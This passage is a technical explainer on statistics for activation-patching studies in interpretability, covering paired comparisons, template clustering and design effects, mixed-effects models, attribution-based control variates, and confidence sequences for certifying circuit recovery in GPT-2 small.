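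Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended pairing, which means comparing two language models question by question instead of comparing their average scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, pairing alone leaves a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and averaging over repeated answers to each problem reduces it to 1 or 2. Much of the noise left after pairing came from the random sampling of tokens, which pairing on problems can't remove. Patching studies that score logits don't have this sampling noise.

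### What patching already pairs

A patching effect is a paired difference. In the earlier table of five prompts, the patched and unpatched scores have a correlation of 0.85, and the mean effect of −1.0 has a standard error of 0.31. Suppose a paper reported only the group means, 3.7 and 2.7, and their standard deviations, 1.13 and 1.34. A reader who treated the scores as separate groups would calculate a standard error of 0.79 and conclude that the patch might do nothing. Readers couldn't calculate the paired standard error from this summary because it omits the correlation.

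The same thing happens more often at the next step, when a study compares components. Readers tend to treat two bars with separate error bars as an unpaired comparison, even if the study used the same prompts for both. In the example with 100 prompts, each head's mean has a 95% interval of about ±0.4. If the means differ by 0.3, the intervals overlap heavily, yet the paired difference is more than three standard errors from zero. Reporting the paired difference with its own standard error avoids this problem.

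Pairing disappears altogether if the study measures the components on different prompts. It partly disappears if the prompts are the same but the donors are not. For two components patched on the same prompt x with the same donor d,

τ_A(x, d) − τ_B(x, d) = Y_A(x, d) − Y_B(x, d),

where Y_A and Y_B are the scores after each patch. The unpatched score cancels, and so does any influence of the prompt or donor that both components share. If the script draws a new donor for each component, only the prompt's shared influence cancels. Suppose this lowers the correlation from 0.9 to 0.6. The standard error then doubles from 0.089 to 0.179, with no saving in computation.

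Simulation researchers call the reuse of random inputs common random numbers. In the university lecture *Efficiency-Improvement Techniques*, Haas (2020) illustrates it with two queues that differ only in how fast they serve customers. Feeding both queues the same sequence of arrivals gives a more precise comparison than simulating each with its own arrivals. Haas recommends separate streams of random numbers for arrivals and service times, because with a single stream the two simulations stop using the same random numbers for the same events.

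A patching script can lose synchronization in the same way. If it draws prompts and donors from one random stream and one component needs an extra draw, every later prompt gets a different donor. The simplest protection is to generate a table of prompts, donors, noise vectors and sampling seeds before the first patch, then run every component on every row. The table can hold several donors per prompt, as long as all components use the same ones.

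Once a researcher has tested both components on the same rows in a deterministic network, the remaining spread in the differences reflects real variation between prompts. The network depends more on A for some prompts and more on B for others. In the example, the differences have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.89. If they follow a bell curve, A has the smaller effect on about 37% of prompts, even though the mean difference is clearly positive. More careful pairing can't reduce this variation, and a researcher should report it because "A matters more than B" is false for those prompts.

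Comparing conditions on different sets of prompts can also cause bias. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) studied an image generator that writes some text before it draws, and replaced that text while keeping the prompt and random seed fixed. For prompts whose subject the model could name correctly, inserting that name raised the score from 0.940 to 1.266, an effect of 0.326. The average score without the inserted text was lower across all prompts, at 0.874, because subjects that the model can name are also easier to draw. Using that average as the baseline would have given an effect of 0.392, about 20% too high, and adding more prompts would not have corrected the error. A patching study runs the same risk if it drops the prompts on which a run failed for one component but keeps them for another.

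### Blocking and counterbalancing

Blocking means sorting prompts into groups of similar prompts, called blocks, and deciding in advance how many to take from each instead of leaving the mix to chance. Templates are natural blocks because sentences with the same frame tend to give similar effects. Prompts can also be grouped by answer token, because models give some tokens higher probability than others whatever the sentence. Grouping by prompt length is useful too, because a difference in length shifts the position of later tokens, so a patch at, say, the tenth token may hit different words in the two prompts.

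The following design balances the names and their order within one IOI template. The effects are invented.

| Names at the start | Who gives the drink | Right answer | Place of the right name | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | John | Mary | first | −1.5 |
| John and Mary | John | Mary | second | −1.1 |
| John and Mary | Mary | John | first | −0.9 |
| Mary and John | Mary | John | second | −0.5 |

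The mean is −1.0. Each name is the right answer in half the prompts, and whichever name is right, it comes first half the time. Psychologists call this counterbalancing. The average is −1.3 when the answer is "Mary" and −0.7 when it is "John". It is −1.2 when the right name comes first and −0.8 when it comes second. A random sample of 100 prompts that happened to include 60 with "Mary" as the answer would have an expected mean of −1.06 instead of −1.0.

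The gain in precision depends on how much of the variance lies between the blocks. Here the name contributes 0.3² and the order 0.2², so the variance between blocks is 0.13. If the effects also have a variance of 0.36 within each row of the table, the total variance is 0.49, and balancing the rows removes 27% of it. With 100 prompts, the standard error falls from 0.070 to 0.060. This gain is worth having because it needs no extra prompts, but it is small compared with the gain pairing can give. The standard error also has to be calculated from the spread within blocks, because the usual formula applied to all 100 effects would still give 0.070.

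Online experiments use the same idea, called stratified sampling. *Subset Selection for Stratified Sampling in Online Controlled Experiments* (2025) cites a case study in which stratification helped Netflix detect smaller effects, as did reweighting the groups afterward. Reweighting is useful for a patching study that has already drawn an unbalanced sample.

Blocking matters more when two conditions can't share a prompt. For example, to test whether a head matters more in longer sentences, a researcher has to compare one-clause prompts with two-clause prompts. If both versions use the same names, verbs and answers, the researcher won't mistake differences in those features for an effect of length.

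*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tests whether Pythia models use a shared mechanism for sentences in which a word appears away from its usual place, such as questions with "who" and clefts like "It was the boy that the man liked". Each of the seven constructions has four templates, one for each combination of living or non-living object and one or two clauses. The study also includes two control tasks. One has a similar distance between the words that matter, and the other has the same answers as the real task, so a patch that merely pushed the model towards those answers would show up in the control.

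### A hundred prompts from ten templates

Prompts from the same template are not independent, and the usual standard error ignores this. Write the effect on prompt j of template t as

τ_tj = μ + u_t + e_tj,

where u_t is the template's departure from the overall mean and e_tj is the prompt's departure from its template's mean. Call their variances B (between templates) and W (within templates). The intraclass correlation, ICC, is B/(B + W), which is also the correlation between two prompts from the same template.

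With k templates and m prompts from each, the template departures average out over only k draws, while the prompt departures average out over all km. The variance of the mean is therefore

B/k + W/(km) = (B + W)/(km) × [1 + (m − 1) ICC].

The first factor on the right is the usual formula for km independent prompts. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. For 100 prompts from 10 templates with an ICC of 0.3, it is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. These 100 prompts carry as much information about μ as 27 independent ones, and the true standard error is 1.9 times what the usual formula gives.

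| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Design effect (ICC 0.3) | Equivalent independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 3.7 | 27 |
| 10 | 100 | 1000 | 30.7 | 33 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 1.3 | 77 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |

Going from 100 to 1000 prompts without adding templates gains almost nothing, because the equivalent number of independent prompts can never exceed k/ICC, where k is the number of templates. With an ICC of 0.3, the limit is 33 for 10 templates and 50 for the 15 templates of the original IOI study, even with 100,000 sentences. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. A researcher can estimate the ICC from the effects themselves, and if it is close to zero, clustering hardly matters.

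A simple correction is to average the effects within each template and treat the template means as the data. If every template has the same number of prompts, the correct standard error is the standard deviation of the k means divided by √k. When k is small, the interval also needs a larger multiplier than 1.96, such as 2.26 for 10 templates. Similarly, the bootstrap needs to resample whole templates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which tests whether a model's tendencies have shifted, resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases because paraphrases of one question are not independent.

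The problem is common in model evaluation. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, cites Miller as reporting standard errors that more than triple when they account for repeated sampling of the same item. Tripling the standard error corresponds to a design effect of nine.

### When the templates are the whole population

Using the design effect assumes that the claim extends beyond the templates in the study. If the claim concerns only these ten templates, weighted equally, the differences between them are not a source of error, because another sample would contain the same ten. The B/k term then drops out, leaving only W/(km).

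For 100 effects from ten templates, with a standard deviation of 0.70 and an ICC of 0.3, the standard error is 0.059 for a claim about those templates and 0.135 for a claim about the wider class of sentences they come from. The usual formula gives 0.070, which is too large for the narrow claim and about half the correct value for the broad one. The data are the same for both claims, so the researcher has to decide which claim to make before choosing a standard error.

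*Bridging Control Variates and Regression Adjustment in A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and Qin, 2025) describes the same choice in online experiments. An analysis can treat the users in the experiment as fixed and draw conclusions about those users, or treat them as a random sample from a larger population, which adds sampling error but allows conclusions about other users.

Psychologists argued about this choice for decades. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticized language experiments that tested many people on a short list of words and then made claims about words in general. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells the thought experiment behind his critique, which Clark took from Coleman. Suppose people perform a task equally well on nouns and verbs. One experimenter tests many people on a random set of nouns and verbs and finds that the nouns are significantly easier. Another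 uses a different set and finds that the verbs are. Both results would replicate if new participants saw the same words, because the nouns and verbs in each set really do differ in difficulty, but neither result supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

In a patching study, templates play the part of Clark's words and the names that fill their slots play the part of the participants.

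Ball and colleagues used GPT-4 to show how much the choice of wording and items can matter. They asked the model to count how often a word appeared in a list, with 500 random lists for each version of the task. For lists of 15 words, accuracy was 61.2% with one wording of the question and 88.6% with another. Sampling error alone would be about ±4 points. Replacing "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy on 20-word lists from 48.2% to 29.6%. Newer models count better, but the argument does not depend on any one model's accuracy.

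This mistake can greatly increase the false positive rate. Suppose a component has no average effect over a wide class of sentences, but its effect varies between templates. With 10 templates, 10 prompts per template and an ICC of 0.3, the usual 95% interval excludes zero in about 31% of studies instead of 5%. With 100 prompts per template, it does so in about 72%. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976) found a similar problem in simulations of psychology experiments. Tests that ignored variation among either people or items could exceed the intended error rate at least tenfold in extreme cases, while Clark's stricter test was too cautious when items varied little.

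In *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) objected that researchers had applied Clark's correction too mechanically. If an experiment matches or counterbalances items across conditions, differences in item difficulty largely cancel, and the simple test is often adequate. This applies only partly to patching. Comparing two heads on the same templates largely cancels differences in template difficulty, but it doesn't remove a tendency for head A to matter more in some templates and head B in others. For a claim about new templates, the relevant ICC is therefore that of the paired differences, which may or may not be much smaller than the ICC of each head's effects.

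Researchers write templates by hand, often by varying one original sentence, so the templates are not a random sample of any population. The clustered standard error is therefore best treated as a rough lower bound on the uncertainty, since ten sentences by one author are probably more alike than ten sentences from a corpus. Extracting varied sentence frames from real text would support a broad claim better than any correction to the error bars.

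### Mixed-effects models

Averaging within templates works when templates are the only source of clustering and all have the same number of prompts. Studies often reuse names, donors and places across templates, which creates several overlapping groups. A mixed-effects model can account for all of these groups at once. Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, recommended such models in place of the separate tests by person and by item that psychologists had adopted after Clark.

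For a comparison of two components, a basic version is

effect = β₀ + β₁c + u_t + v_t c + w_d + e,

where c is 0 for component A and 1 for component B. The fixed effects β₀ and β₁ are the average effect of A and the average difference between the components. The random effects describe how groups depart from these averages. Template t shifts both effects by u_t and changes the difference between them by v_t, while donor d shifts both by w_d. The software estimates the variance of each random effect and uses it to calculate the uncertainty of β₁.

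The term v_t, called a random slope, is easy to leave out, but it lets the difference between the two components vary across templates. Since u_t is the same for both components, it cancels from their difference. A model with only u_t therefore treats the difference as constant across templates and can produce an interval that is far too narrow for a claim about new ones. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also suggests adding random slopes when a condition varies within items, unless the software then fails to find a solution.

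Boguraev and colleagues trained interventions that replace a single direction in a language model's activations, then used a mixed-effects model to analyze how well interventions trained on some constructions worked on others. The fixed effects were whether the training set included the tested construction and whether the objects matched in animacy (living or non-living). The random effects were the training set and the tested construction. Both fixed effects were positive and significant at several positions in the sentence. These random effects suit a claim about constructions in general, although seven constructions give only a rough estimate of how much constructions vary.

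*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) used mixed-effects models to analyse the effects of steering vectors. Steering a Qwen model along one direction changed its choice between positive and negative words with a slope of 0.795 (95% interval 0.771 to 0.820). For neutral words, such as "apple" and "banana", the slope was 0.03 and its interval included zero. The narrow first interval applies to new word pairs if the mixed-effects model allows the slope to vary between pairs. Otherwise, it mainly describes the pairs tested.

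A random effect for the wrong source of variation leaves the main question unanswered. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) analysed 57 combinations of language models and prompts, with a random effect for the language model but none for the prompt. The estimated variance between models was negligible, which suggests that the result holds across models. The study used only three wordings per prompting style, so it gives much weaker evidence that the result holds for other wordings.

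### Correcting exact patching with attribution scores

Unlike pairing and blocking, which change which runs a researcher makes, covariate adjustment changes the calculation afterwards. It needs a second quantity that correlates with the effect and whose average the researcher knows more precisely. In simulation this quantity is called a control variate. In online experiments the method is usually called CUPED, after *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2013), which took the second quantity from data on users before the experiment.

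Attribution scores are a better covariate for patching experiments than the more obvious choice, the unpatched logit difference, because they approximate the patching effect itself. The unpatched logit difference has already been subtracted in computing the effect. In the five-prompt table, its correlation with the effect is 0.02, so it explains almost none of the remaining variation.

Suppose a researcher computes attribution scores g for one component on N prompts and exact effects τ on a random n of them. The adjusted estimate is

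mean of τ over n − θ × (mean of g over n − mean of g over N).

If the n prompts have unusually large attribution scores, their exact effects are probably too large, and the second term corrects for that. For example, suppose the exact mean is −1.05, the mean attribution score is −1.10 on the n prompts and −1.00 on all N, and θ is 0.8. The adjusted estimate is then −1.05 − 0.8 × (−0.10), or −0.97.

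To find the variance, note that the n prompts are part of the N. The difference between the two attribution means has variance Var(g)(1/n − 1/N), and its covariance with the exact mean is Cov(τ, g)(1/n − 1/N). The variance of the estimate is therefore

Var(τ)/n − (1/n − 1/N) × [2θ Cov(τ, g) − θ² Var(g)].

The best θ is Cov(τ, g)/Var(g), the slope of a regression of exact effects on attribution scores. Substituting it gives

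Var(τ)/n × [1 − r²(1 − n/N)],

where r is the correlation between τ and g across prompts. For r = 0.8, n = 100 and N = 2000, the factor in brackets is 1 − 0.64 × 0.95, or 0.39. The standard error falls by 37%, as if the researcher had patched 255 prompts exactly. The part of the effect that attribution predicts averages out over 2000 prompts, while the rest still averages out over only 100.

The estimate targets the exact average effect even if the attribution scores are inaccurate. If every score is too high by the same amount, the error cancels from the difference between the two means, and if every score is twice as large as it should be, the fitted θ is half as large.

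A weak correlation makes the adjustment useless, because the gain depends on r².

| Correlation r | Variance factor | Equivalent number of exact prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 131 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 255 |
| 0.95 | 0.14 | 701 |

Computing the attribution scores also takes compute, so the adjustment must reduce variance even more to be worthwhile. Glynn (1994), in *Efficiency Improvement Techniques*, gives a framework for weighing lower variance against longer computation per observation, and Haas gives the usual measure, one divided by the product of the two. For all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, patching 100 prompts exactly and computing attribution scores on 2000 takes about 22,400 forward passes, counting a backward pass as two. With r = 0.8 for every head, plain patching would need about 37,200 passes for the same precision, so the adjustment saves 40%. With r =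 0.5, plain patching would need about 19,100, so it would be the better choice. The adjustment isn't useful for a single head, because running the exact patch on all 2000 prompts takes less compute than computing the gradients.

The correlation that matters here is across prompts for one component. Papers more often report the correlation across components or layers, which can be high because components with large average effects also get large average scores. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reports a correlation of 0.946 between attribution and exact patching in GR00T N1.7. That figure compares two sets of effects within the model and doesn't measure whether attribution tracks the differences between prompts. In a second model, attribution predicted the largest positive effect for one type of change to the instructions,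 but the exact effect was negative.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a reliability score that compares the curvature of the output metric with the linear estimate. A high score suggests that the linear approximation is poor. Attribution can still be a good control variate in that case, because an error that is the same on every prompt doesn't reduce its correlation with the exact effect. The direct way to check is to plot exact effects against attribution scores on the n prompts that have both.

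Setting the coefficient θ to 1 can increase the variance, even though attribution scores have the same units as exact effects. If the two have equal standard deviations, θ = 1 lowers the variance when r is above 0.5 and raises it when r is below 0.5. At r = 0.4 it raises the variance by 19%, whereas the fitted coefficient would lower it by 15%. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) estimated averages over text generated by a language model and found that a correction without a fitted coefficient increased the variance on some prompts. It tested fitting a coefficient as a remedy.

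Such failures are rare in online experiments but can be large. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when ByteDance used one coefficient for the treatment and control groups together, the standard error more than tripled in about 0.1% of experiments. The paper recommends a separate coefficient for each group. In patching, this corresponds to fitting θ separately for each component, or directly to the paired difference between two components.

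Fitting θ on the same prompts that it corrects introduces a small bias, which is negligible for one coefficient and 100 prompts. The bias can matter for a more flexible adjustment that also uses the template, the prompt length and other features. *Optimal Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Najmi and Keselman, 2026) avoids it by splitting the data into parts, fitting each part's adjustment on the other parts, and averaging the results.

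### A direct test in language models

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) tested a correction of this type in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They took each head's average attribution score and added the average gap between exact and attributed effects on calibration prompts. This is the adjusted estimate with θ fixed at 1, except that the calibration prompts were separate from the prompts under analysis. They tested all 1152 heads of Qwen3-8B and all 784 heads of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 50 groups of prompts for calibration and 100 for evaluation.

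On a factual-completion task, the correction reduced the error in the heads' average effects by 75% in one model and 79% in the other, compared with uncorrected attribution. It brought no clear gain on subject-verb agreement. On IOI, it made no clear difference in Qwen3 and increased the error by 52% in Qwen2.5.

The failure probably came from how Zhang, Zheng and Wang chose the calibration measurements. On each prompt they patched the heads with the largest attribution scores, so a head entered the calibration data mainly on prompts where its score was unusually large. A head's average gap on those prompts may differ from its average gap over all prompts, and adding more measurements chosen this way would not correct the difference. The variance formula assumes that prompts are chosen at random for each head.

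Another of their experiments shows the value of a representative sample more directly. For one prompt at a time in Gemma-2-9B, they exactly measured 64 neurons spread evenly over the range of attribution scores, then shifted the estimates for all unmeasured neurons by the median gap between measurement and estimate. With a total of 256 exact measurements, this lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure the neurons with the largest scores. When they instead took the median gap from the highest-ranked neurons, the error rose in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled for IOI in Gemma.

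The 75% to 79% reduction measures improvement over uncorrected attribution, whose main fault is bias. It therefore doesn't test the factor of 0.39, which compares the adjusted estimate with plain exact patching. Zhang, Zheng and Wang also compared their correction with a direct average of the same exact measurements, which had 5.8 to 14.9 times as much error as the correction. But those measurements covered only 10% to 28% of the heads, so the direct average had no data for most heads, while the correction could use their attribution scores.

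A fair test would measure every head on the same random sample of prompts, compute the plain and adjusted averages, compare both with the exact effects on a much larger set of prompts, and repeat this for many samples. Nobody appears to have published such a test for patching, or a comparison of blocked and unblocked prompt samples. The savings calculated here for blocking and control variates therefore come from theory, not from measurements in language models.

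## Confidence intervals, sample size and when to stop

Pairing, blocking and covariate adjustment reduce the number of prompts a study needs, but the researcher still has to choose that number. The simplest way is to fix it before the first run. Asiaee notes that interpretability researchers often check results as they arrive and then decide whether to continue. If they stop when the results look favourable, an ordinary 95% confidence interval can miss the true value far more than 5% of the time. Some intervals allow for repeated checking, but they are wider.

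### Planning the number of prompts

To estimate a mean patching effect to within ±h at 95% confidence, a researcher needs about

n = (1.96σ/h)²

independent prompts, where σ is the standard deviation of the effects. With σ = 0.70 logits, as in the five-prompt example, and h = 0.1, that is 189 prompts.

Detecting an effect takes more prompts than this formula gives. If the true mean effect is 0.1 logits, an interval of ±0.1 will exclude zero only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many prompts, because 1.96 in the formula becomes 1.96 + 0.84.

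The planned sample size is approximate because σ usually comes from a small pilot study. An estimate of σ from twenty pilot prompts has a typical error of 16%, and since n depends on σ², the planned number can easily be a third too high or too low. If prompts share templates, the researcher also has to multiply n by the design effect.

### Why repeated checks break an ordinary interval

A 95% interval misses the true mean in 5% of studies if the researcher computes it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Suppose a head has no average effect, but the researcher recomputes the interval after every 10 prompts and stops as soon as it excludes zero. Each check is another chance of a false finding, so the overall chance is more than 5%.

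*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated repeated testing in surveys that ask people to choose between two profiles with random attributes. The true effect was zero, and the simulated researcher ran an ordinary 5% test after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2500. About 35% of the studies produced a false positive at some point. That is fewer than 241 independent tests would produce, because successive checks share most of their data. But Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, point out that a researcher who continues until the result is significant will always get a significant result eventually. The ratio of the estimate to its standard error keeps fluctuating, and given enough data it will pass any fixed cutoff.

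Stopping once the interval is narrow enough is usually safer than stopping once the estimate looks favourable, because the width doesn't depend directly on whether the estimate is favourable. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that it can still go wrong. If the first ten prompts all score exactly 1, their standard deviation is zero, so the ordinary interval has zero width and the researcher stops with false certainty.

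### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, one for each sample size, with a joint guarantee:

P(μ is in Cₙ for every n ≥ 1) ≥ 0.95.

With ordinary intervals, each Cₙ has a 95% chance of containing μ, but the chance that all of them do is much lower. A confidence sequence raises that joint chance to at least 95%, so the researcher can check after every prompt, stop for any reason, or resume after stopping. The guarantee doesn't cover the point estimate, which tends to be too large if the researcher stopped because the result looked strong.

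Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, found that a confidence sequence, which stays valid however often the results are checked, can be less than twice as wide as an ordinary interval, even as the sample grows 100,000-fold. The formula in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* gives a similar figure. With 100 independent units, an ordinary interval extends 1.98 standard errors to either side, and the best-tuned confidence sequence extends 3.10. The confidence sequence would need about 2.4 times as many units to match the ordinary interval's width.

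Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary intervals, but stopping early can make up for this when the effect is larger than expected. In the same paper's simulations, early stopping saved more than 20% of the planned sample on average when the true effect was 25% larger than planned, and 65% to 80% when it was two to three times the planned size. The extra width matters more for weak effects. In a survey of 18,021 people about asylum seekers, ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects at the final sample size, while confidence sequences excluded it for 20.

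A researcher who knows the largest sample they can run can use narrower intervals. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) derives intervals that allow unlimited checking between a minimum and a maximum sample size, but not beyond. Drug trials use a similar method with a small number of planned checks. For patching a small model, running a generous fixed number of prompts is often easier than using these sequential methods, which are more useful when each run takes a lot of compute.

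### Certified Interventional Fidelity step by step

Asiaee applied confidence sequences to patching in a procedure called Certified Interventional Fidelity. The researcher first declares a distribution of prompts, such as IOI sentences with random templates and names, and a distribution of interventions. The intervention distribution covers whatever the study varies about the patch, such as the donor or the set of heads, and has a single member if the patch is always the same. The estimand is the average score over prompts and interventions drawn from these distributions.

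The next step is to choose a score between 0 and 1. For denoising, Asiaee used normalised recovery:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is the logit difference in the run of that name. Recovery is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean score. To keep the score within bounds, Asiaee replaced values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, which is called clipping.

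The researcher draws a prompt and an intervention, runs the model, adds the new score to the sample, updates the confidence interval and repeats. To certify an average recovery of at least 0.90, the researcher stops when the lower end of the interval reaches 0.90. If the budget runs out first, the claim remains uncertified but may still be true.

The simplest interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the scores. For a sample size fixed in advance and an error rate δ, its half-width is

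√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's interval needs 738 samples for a half-width of 0.05. The usual interval based on the standard deviation would need at most 385, because scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. But Hoeffding's interval is valid in small samples, where the usual one is only approximate.

This version is still valid only if the data are checked once. To cover every sample size, Asiaee divided the 5% error rate, δ, among all of them, giving sample size n a share of 6δ/(π²n²) so that the shares add up to δ. Because each share is tiny, the interval is much wider, and a half-width of 0.05 now requires 4172 samples.

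### Betting against a candidate mean

Recovery scores often lie close together, which makes Hoeffding's interval wasteful. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed a confidence sequence that becomes narrower when the scores vary less. For each candidate mean m between 0 and 1, the researcher starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets against m. After n scores Y₁ to Yₙ, the capital is

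Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m)).

The researcher chooses each bet λ from earlier scores only. A positive λ increases the capital when the score is above the candidate mean m, and a negative λ increases it when the score is below m. If m is the true mean, the bets are fair and the expected capital stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore rule out any m whose capital reaches 20, and the remaining candidates form the 95% confidence sequence.

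If every score is 0.6 and the candidate mean is 0.5, a bet of λ = 0.5 multiplies the capital by 1.05 with each score and takes it past 20 after 62 scores. If instead 60% of scores are 1 and the rest are 0, the mean is still 0.6, but the same bet raises the capital by 25% after a 1 and lowers it by 25% after a 0. One of each leaves 94% of the capital. Even with the best constant bet, λ = 0.4, reaching 20 typically takes about 150 scores. Hoeffding's interval has the same width in both cases for the same number of scores.

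### Recovery by IOI circuits in GPT-2 small

Asiaee denoised five sets of attention heads in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The table shows how many samples, up to a limit of 2000, were needed to certify an average recovery of 0.90 or 0.95.

| Heads restored | Mean recovery | 0.90, Hoeffding | 0.90, betting | 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | over 2000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | over 2000 | 118 | 1545 |
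| 9 | 0.970 | 1973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1875 | 102 | 357 |

The betting method certified the 13-head circuit at 0.90 after 102 samples, while the Hoeffding method needed 1875. After 2000 samples, the half-widths were about 0.005 for betting and 0.070 for Hoeffding. The 102 samples are close to the minimum for this version of the betting method, because Asiaee limited λ to between −0.5 and 0.5. With that limit, even perfect recovery on every prompt would take 64 samples to certify at 0.90.

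Asiaee reports that, across the experiments, certification took 10 to 30 times fewer samples with betting intervals than with Hoeffding's interval, which few patching studies use. Compared with an ordinary interval at a planned sample size, a betting interval is somewhat wider, but researchers can keep checking it as they collect data.

Recovery in the table also depended little on circuit size, with three heads recovering almost as much as 13. A threshold of 0.90 can't distinguish between these circuits, since all of them pass it after a similar number of samples.

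### Comparing two simplified networks

Asiaee's other experiments used a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Asiaee made simplified versions with fewer than the original 512 units in one hidden layer and tested whether they behaved like the original under patching. In each test, every remaining unit had a fixed probability, the swap probability, of taking its value from a different image. Asiaee made the same swaps in both networks and compared their predictions. Fidelity is the share of tests in which the predictions matched.

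One comparison used two 256-unit networks, one made by merging units using learned formulas and the other by removing units at random. It ran both on the same tests, with swapped values in half the units. The merged network's rate of disagreement with the original was lower by 0.033. The betting interval for this difference had a half-width of 0.016 and excluded zero, while Hoeffding's had a half-width of 0.067 and included zero. Hoeffding's interval does not narrow when pairing lowers the variance. It is actually wider for paired differences, because a difference between two scores can range from −1 to 1, twice the range of a single score.

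The swap probability had a large influence on fidelity. The merged network with 256 units had a fidelity of 0.984 at a swap probability of 0.1 and 0.559 at 0.5, where no simplified network reached 0.90. With 128 units, merging scored 0.956 and removing the least variable units scored 0.917 at a swap probability of 0.1, but at 0.5 merging scored 0.483 and removal scored 0.493.

Asiaee also varied the metric, using matching predictions and two measures of distance between the networks' outputs. For swap probabilities up to 0.2, all three metrics gave fidelities between 0.94 and 0.99, with overlapping intervals. At 0.5, fidelity was 0.674 with matching predictions and 0.578 with one of the distance measures, a clipped KL divergence, and the intervals did not overlap. This test covered only the digit network, so how much the metric matters for the IOI circuits is unknown.

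Asiaee also used the digit network to check the intervals, running 500 repeated evaluations. Some used a stopping rule designed to cause errors, in which the interval was checked every 10 samples and sampling stopped as soon as the interval excluded a preselected value. The lowest coverage of any betting interval was 93.0%, for intervals with a nominal level of 90%. Under the stopping rule, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of evaluations and the 99% intervals in 99.2%. Hoeffding's intervals contained it every time, which suggests they are wider than necessary.

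### Sampling likely failures on purpose

Researchers often want to concentrate on interventions that are likely to fail, but the plain average of such a sample is a biased estimate of the average over the declared distribution. Importance weighting corrects this by giving less weight to interventions that are overrepresented in the sample. Suppose 10% of donors are difficult and give a recovery of 0.5, while the rest give a recovery of 1, so the true average is 0.95. If a researcher draws 70% of the sample from the declared distribution and 30% from the difficult group alone, difficult donors make up 37% of the sample and the plain average is 0.815.

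Each donor's weight is its probability under the declared distribution divided by its probability of entering the sample. Difficult donors get a weight of 0.10/0.37, or 0.27, and the others get 0.90/0.63, or 1.43. The expected weighted average is again 0.95. Because 70% of draws always come from the declared distribution, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or 1.43. The researcher can keep changing which interventions to favour, as long as each choice depends only on earlier results. Asiaee's guarantee applies to adaptive choices of intervention when the prompts are still drawn at random.

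The weights can make the estimate less precise. They multiply the half-width of Hoeffding's interval by 1.43, which roughly doubles the number of samples needed. They can also add variation. Even if recovery were perfect with every donor in the example, the weighted scores would range from 0.27 to 1.43. Weighting the shortfall (1 − recovery) instead avoids this, because a shortfall of zero stays zero whatever its weight.

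Adaptive sampling did not save samples in Asiaee's direct comparison, which repeated each test with five random seeds. To certify that a poor network had a fidelity below 0.70, the median was 88 samples with ordinary random sampling, 118 with a sampler that learned from past failures, and 201 with one that always favoured units with large outgoing weights. To certify a better network at 0.90 or more, the medians were 1217, 3800 and 1708, in the same order. Asiaee concludes that learning from failures helps to find them. The sampler that learned from failures needed fewer samples than the weight-based one on every seed in the first task, but random sampling had the lowest median in both tasks. The comparison measured how soon an interval crossed a threshold, but a researcher looking for examples of failure may care more about how many different ones turn up.

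### When recovery has a small denominator

Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores makes recovery unstable when that gap is small. Take two prompts with invented results.

| Prompt | Gap, clean − corrupted | Restored, patched − corrupted | Recovery | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 2.05 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

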